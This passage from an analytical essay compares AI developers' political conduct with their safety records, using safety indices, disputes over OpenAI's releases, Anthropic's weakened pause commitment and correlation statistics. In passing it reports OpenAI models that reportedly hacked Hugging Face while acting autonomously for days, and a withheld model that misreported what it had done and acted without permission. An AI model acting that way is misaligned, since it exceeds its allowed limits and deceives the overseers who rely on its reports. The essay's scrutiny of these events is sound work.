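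In both studies, the danger comes from weaker enforcement, which could tempt even a company with ordinary values. Neither study shows that companies with political influence have worse values.

Other researchers have asked whether companies that behave responsibly in one area also do so in politics. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) compared US companies' greenhouse gas emissions with their lobbying spending between 2006 and 2009, and found that the cleanest and the dirtiest companies both spent more on lobbying than those in between. This finding transfers fairly well to AI developers, since careful and careless ones both have reasons to influence AI law, so lobbying spending alone would be a poor guide to a developer's conduct on safety.

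*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for the idea of cover. It shows that the charitable foundations of large US companies direct some of their giving in ways that resemble the companies' political donations. It estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending. But the idea of cover also implies that companies using charity this way behave worse elsewhere, which the study did not test.

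### Three measures of safety

Three studies score most of the developers on safety.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of the three and has 37 indicators.

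| Developer | Political rating (0–3) | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index (0–4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.00 | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 2.00 | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 2.00 | 73.3% | 18% | Not covered |
| Meta | 1.50 | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| OpenAI | 1.00 | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| xAI | Not ranked | Not covered | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI has the lowest political rating but comes first or second on every measure of safety, which is the clearest evidence against the shared-culture explanation. This evidence would be stronger if the measures depended less on what companies publish about themselves. OpenAI may be better than its rivals at writing documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not follow its own policy. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its policy to share.

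The scores are also low in absolute terms. Anthropic has the highest score for safety frameworks, at 34%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's handling of particular models has been more mixed than its scores suggest. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. In its safety report, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but was treating it as if it had.

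The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that had begun requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks a month earlier. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

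OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also admitted that, without a definitive way to measure autonomy, it had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Encode's Nathan Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

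OpenAI may be right about what its framework meant. But it published its clarification in the model's own safety report, so it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour as it released the model. A framework is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can interpret it this way. The Midas Project sees the episode as part of a pattern, arguing in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

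The dispute resumed in July, after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, writes that the models reportedly worked on their own for days. These were newer models, so this does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy. The incident did raise the more serious question of whether the newer models had reached "critical" capability. Under the framework, OpenAI is to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston thought the models seemed to have reached it, though Johnston conceded that the definition left room for doubt. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report.

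OpenAI then became more cautious. In August it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. In the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pressed ahead with a task without asking permission. The model was worse than its predecessor in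 both respects, although more capable overall.

Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of care than any policy document. The evidence is limited, though, because customers also dislike software that misreports its work, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

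OpenAI's politics and its safety conduct both improved in the second half of 2026. This is consistent with both coming from the same company culture, but the Hugging Face hack also gave the company an urgent reason to change both at once, so the timing does not show that one depends on the other.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic shares the best political rating, yet in February 2026 it weakened its most important safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The new version commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

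In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

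The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is open to criticism, but poor evidence that its safety work is strong. METR had to see the withheld examples to reach its conclusion about monitoring.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, organised a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. Anthropic's main answer on that point is its argument about less careful rivals, but that argument is no defence against the charge that Anthropic is itself setting the pace.

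Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic came first with only a C+. Despite its many signatures, the statement is weaker evidence than METR's review, because most signatories had seen only public information.

Anthropic's record partly fits the explanation that a good political reputation protects a company from scrutiny when it weakens its safety commitments. Anthropic weakened its commitments while its political reputation stayed good, but it still drew plenty of scrutiny. Developers with worse political reputations also weakened similar commitments.

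### The other four developers and the race

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time.

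Competitive pressure explains the retreats on safety better than culture or cover does, since four developers with quite different political records made similar retreats. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets them as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them. Competitive pressure explains political conduct less well. If it made that conduct worse too, OpenAI's should not have improved in late 2026, when competition was as intense as ever.

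Meta and xAI also fit poorly with the idea that a shared culture shapes both a company's political conduct and its safety practices. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index, partly because its safety framework became more detailed, while it put $65 million into its own political committees. xAI took almost no part in the fights over state safety laws, but it fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, dropped specific danger thresholds from an earlier draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

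The scores of Google and Microsoft support the idea that separate departments handle political conduct and safety. Both companies did well on the CPA-Zicklin Index, but their safety frameworks score only 12% and 25%, respectively, on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a company can clearly have well-developed rules for political spending and incomplete ones for dangerous models.

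### What a correlation can and cannot show

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here a positive figure would mean that companies with better political conduct also tend to do better on safety.

With so few companies, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Six companies can be ranked in 720 ways, and 21 of these (2.9%) have a correlation of 0.83 or more with any given ranking. The next lower possible value is 0.77, and 5.1% of the rankings reach at least that, so a correlation must be 0.83 or more to pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. The threshold rises to 0.90 with five companies and to 1.00, a perfect match, with four.

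Across the four companies with both a political rating and a safety ranking, the rank correlation is 0.21. The AI Safety Index omits Microsoft, and xAI has too little evidence for a political rating. Anthropic and Google tie for first in politics, so each gets a rank of 1.5, followed by Meta at 3 and OpenAI at 4. In the index, Anthropic is 1, OpenAI 2, Google 3 and Meta 4. Subtracting the average rank (2.5) from every rank, multiplying each company's two results and adding the products gives 1.0. Dividing by √(4.5 × 5.0), which adjusts for the spread of each set of ranks, gives 0.21.

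| Safety measure | Companies | Rank correlation | Chance of a figure at least this high if there is no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 4 | 0.21 | 42% |
| White House commitments | 5 | −0.22 | 70% |
| Safety frameworks | 5 | −0.34 | 75% |

None of these results comes close to passing. The comparison with the AI Safety Index could not have passed with any safety scores. Because Anthropic and Google tie in politics, even the best possible agreement would occur by chance one time in 12, or 8.3%.

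The figure of 0.21 is also sensitive to which ratings are included. Adding xAI, which has only one political score, would change it to −0.11. Replacing OpenAI's political rating with its rating for late 2026 alone would raise it to 0.63. The index overlaps with the political ratings, since one of its indicators covers lobbying and another supplied the evidence on how Meta treats dissent. The four companies stay in the same order when the two groups containing those indicators are left out, so the overlap does not affect the result.

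Timing is a more basic problem, because hardball can only predict safety conduct that comes after it. The White House study stops at the end of 2024, before the political conduct covered by the ratings began, and the index stops in June 2026, six months before the ratings do. A proper test would rate companies' political conduct now and their safety conduct in a year or two.

By a standard approximation, a study would also need about two dozen companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. There are not that many frontier developers, so statistics of this kind will probably never settle the question. Failure to find a significant correlation is not evidence that there is no link.

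### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Someone who suspects a link between political hardball and conduct on safety can still ask how much hardball should change their opinion of a company. The figures in this illustration are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is 50% likely to break an important safety commitment. Suppose 60% of the companies that later break commitments play hardball, and 40% of the rest do. Out of 200 such companies, 100 will break a commitment, and 60 of those play hardball. Of the other 100, 40 play hardball. So 60 of the 100 companies that play hardball will break a commitment, and an observer who sees the developer play hardball should raise their estimate from 50% to 60%.

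That change is small, even though the assumption is fairly generous. An observer who started at 20% would move only to 27%. Direct evidence can change the estimate much more. If 80% of the companies that would later break commitments failed a safety audit, and 20% of the others did, a failed audit would move the estimate from 50% to 80%.

Several acts of hardball by one company should not each count as independent evidence. Three independent acts would raise the estimate from 50% to 77%, but a company's subpoenas, complaints and misleading statements often come from the same few executives, so the later acts reveal little about them that the first did not.

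### What the treatment of critics does reveal

A narrower inference has better support. How a company treats its critics affects whether outsiders can find out about its safety failures at all.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does and that a competent body can make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. SB 53 provides for penalties but leaves developers to write their own frameworks, so somebody has to compare what a developer promises in its framework with what it does.

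In February 2026, The Midas Project noticed the discrepancy, with support from Calvin. OpenAI had subpoenaed both six months earlier. The subpoenas did not prevent this scrutiny, but a somewhat heavier burden could have closed a group as small as The Midas Project. Another group might have noticed the discrepancy, since the documents were public, but few organisations do this work.

Researchers who look for flaws in the models face a similar risk. Wang and colleagues found that 16 companies scored an average of 34.4% on their promise to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and eight scored zero. They link this to earlier research that found unclear company policies leave researchers afraid of legal action. Employees are the other main source of information. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers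 thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies.

OpenAI does accept some scrutiny, and the same reviewers praised its use of outside testers. But a company chooses its testers and often pays them, while it can control a watchdog only through pressure.

If companies pressure critics into exposing fewer breaches, a clean record becomes weaker evidence that a company has kept its safety commitments. In another invented example, 40% of companies seriously breach a safety commitment in a given year, and outsiders expose 80% of the breaches. There is then a 12% chance that a company with no exposed breach has committed one. If companies put enough pressure on critics to halve the exposure rate to 40%, and the breach rate stays the same, the chance rises to 29%.

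This reasoning holds regardless of executives' character or whether they meant to intimidate anyone. It also agrees with the research on fraud and workplace deaths, where weaker enforcement led to the harm. An assessor who sees a developer burden its critics should therefore give less weight to the absence of reported safety failures at that developer and ask for independent checks instead. Illinois's yearly audits will start to provide such checks in January 2028.
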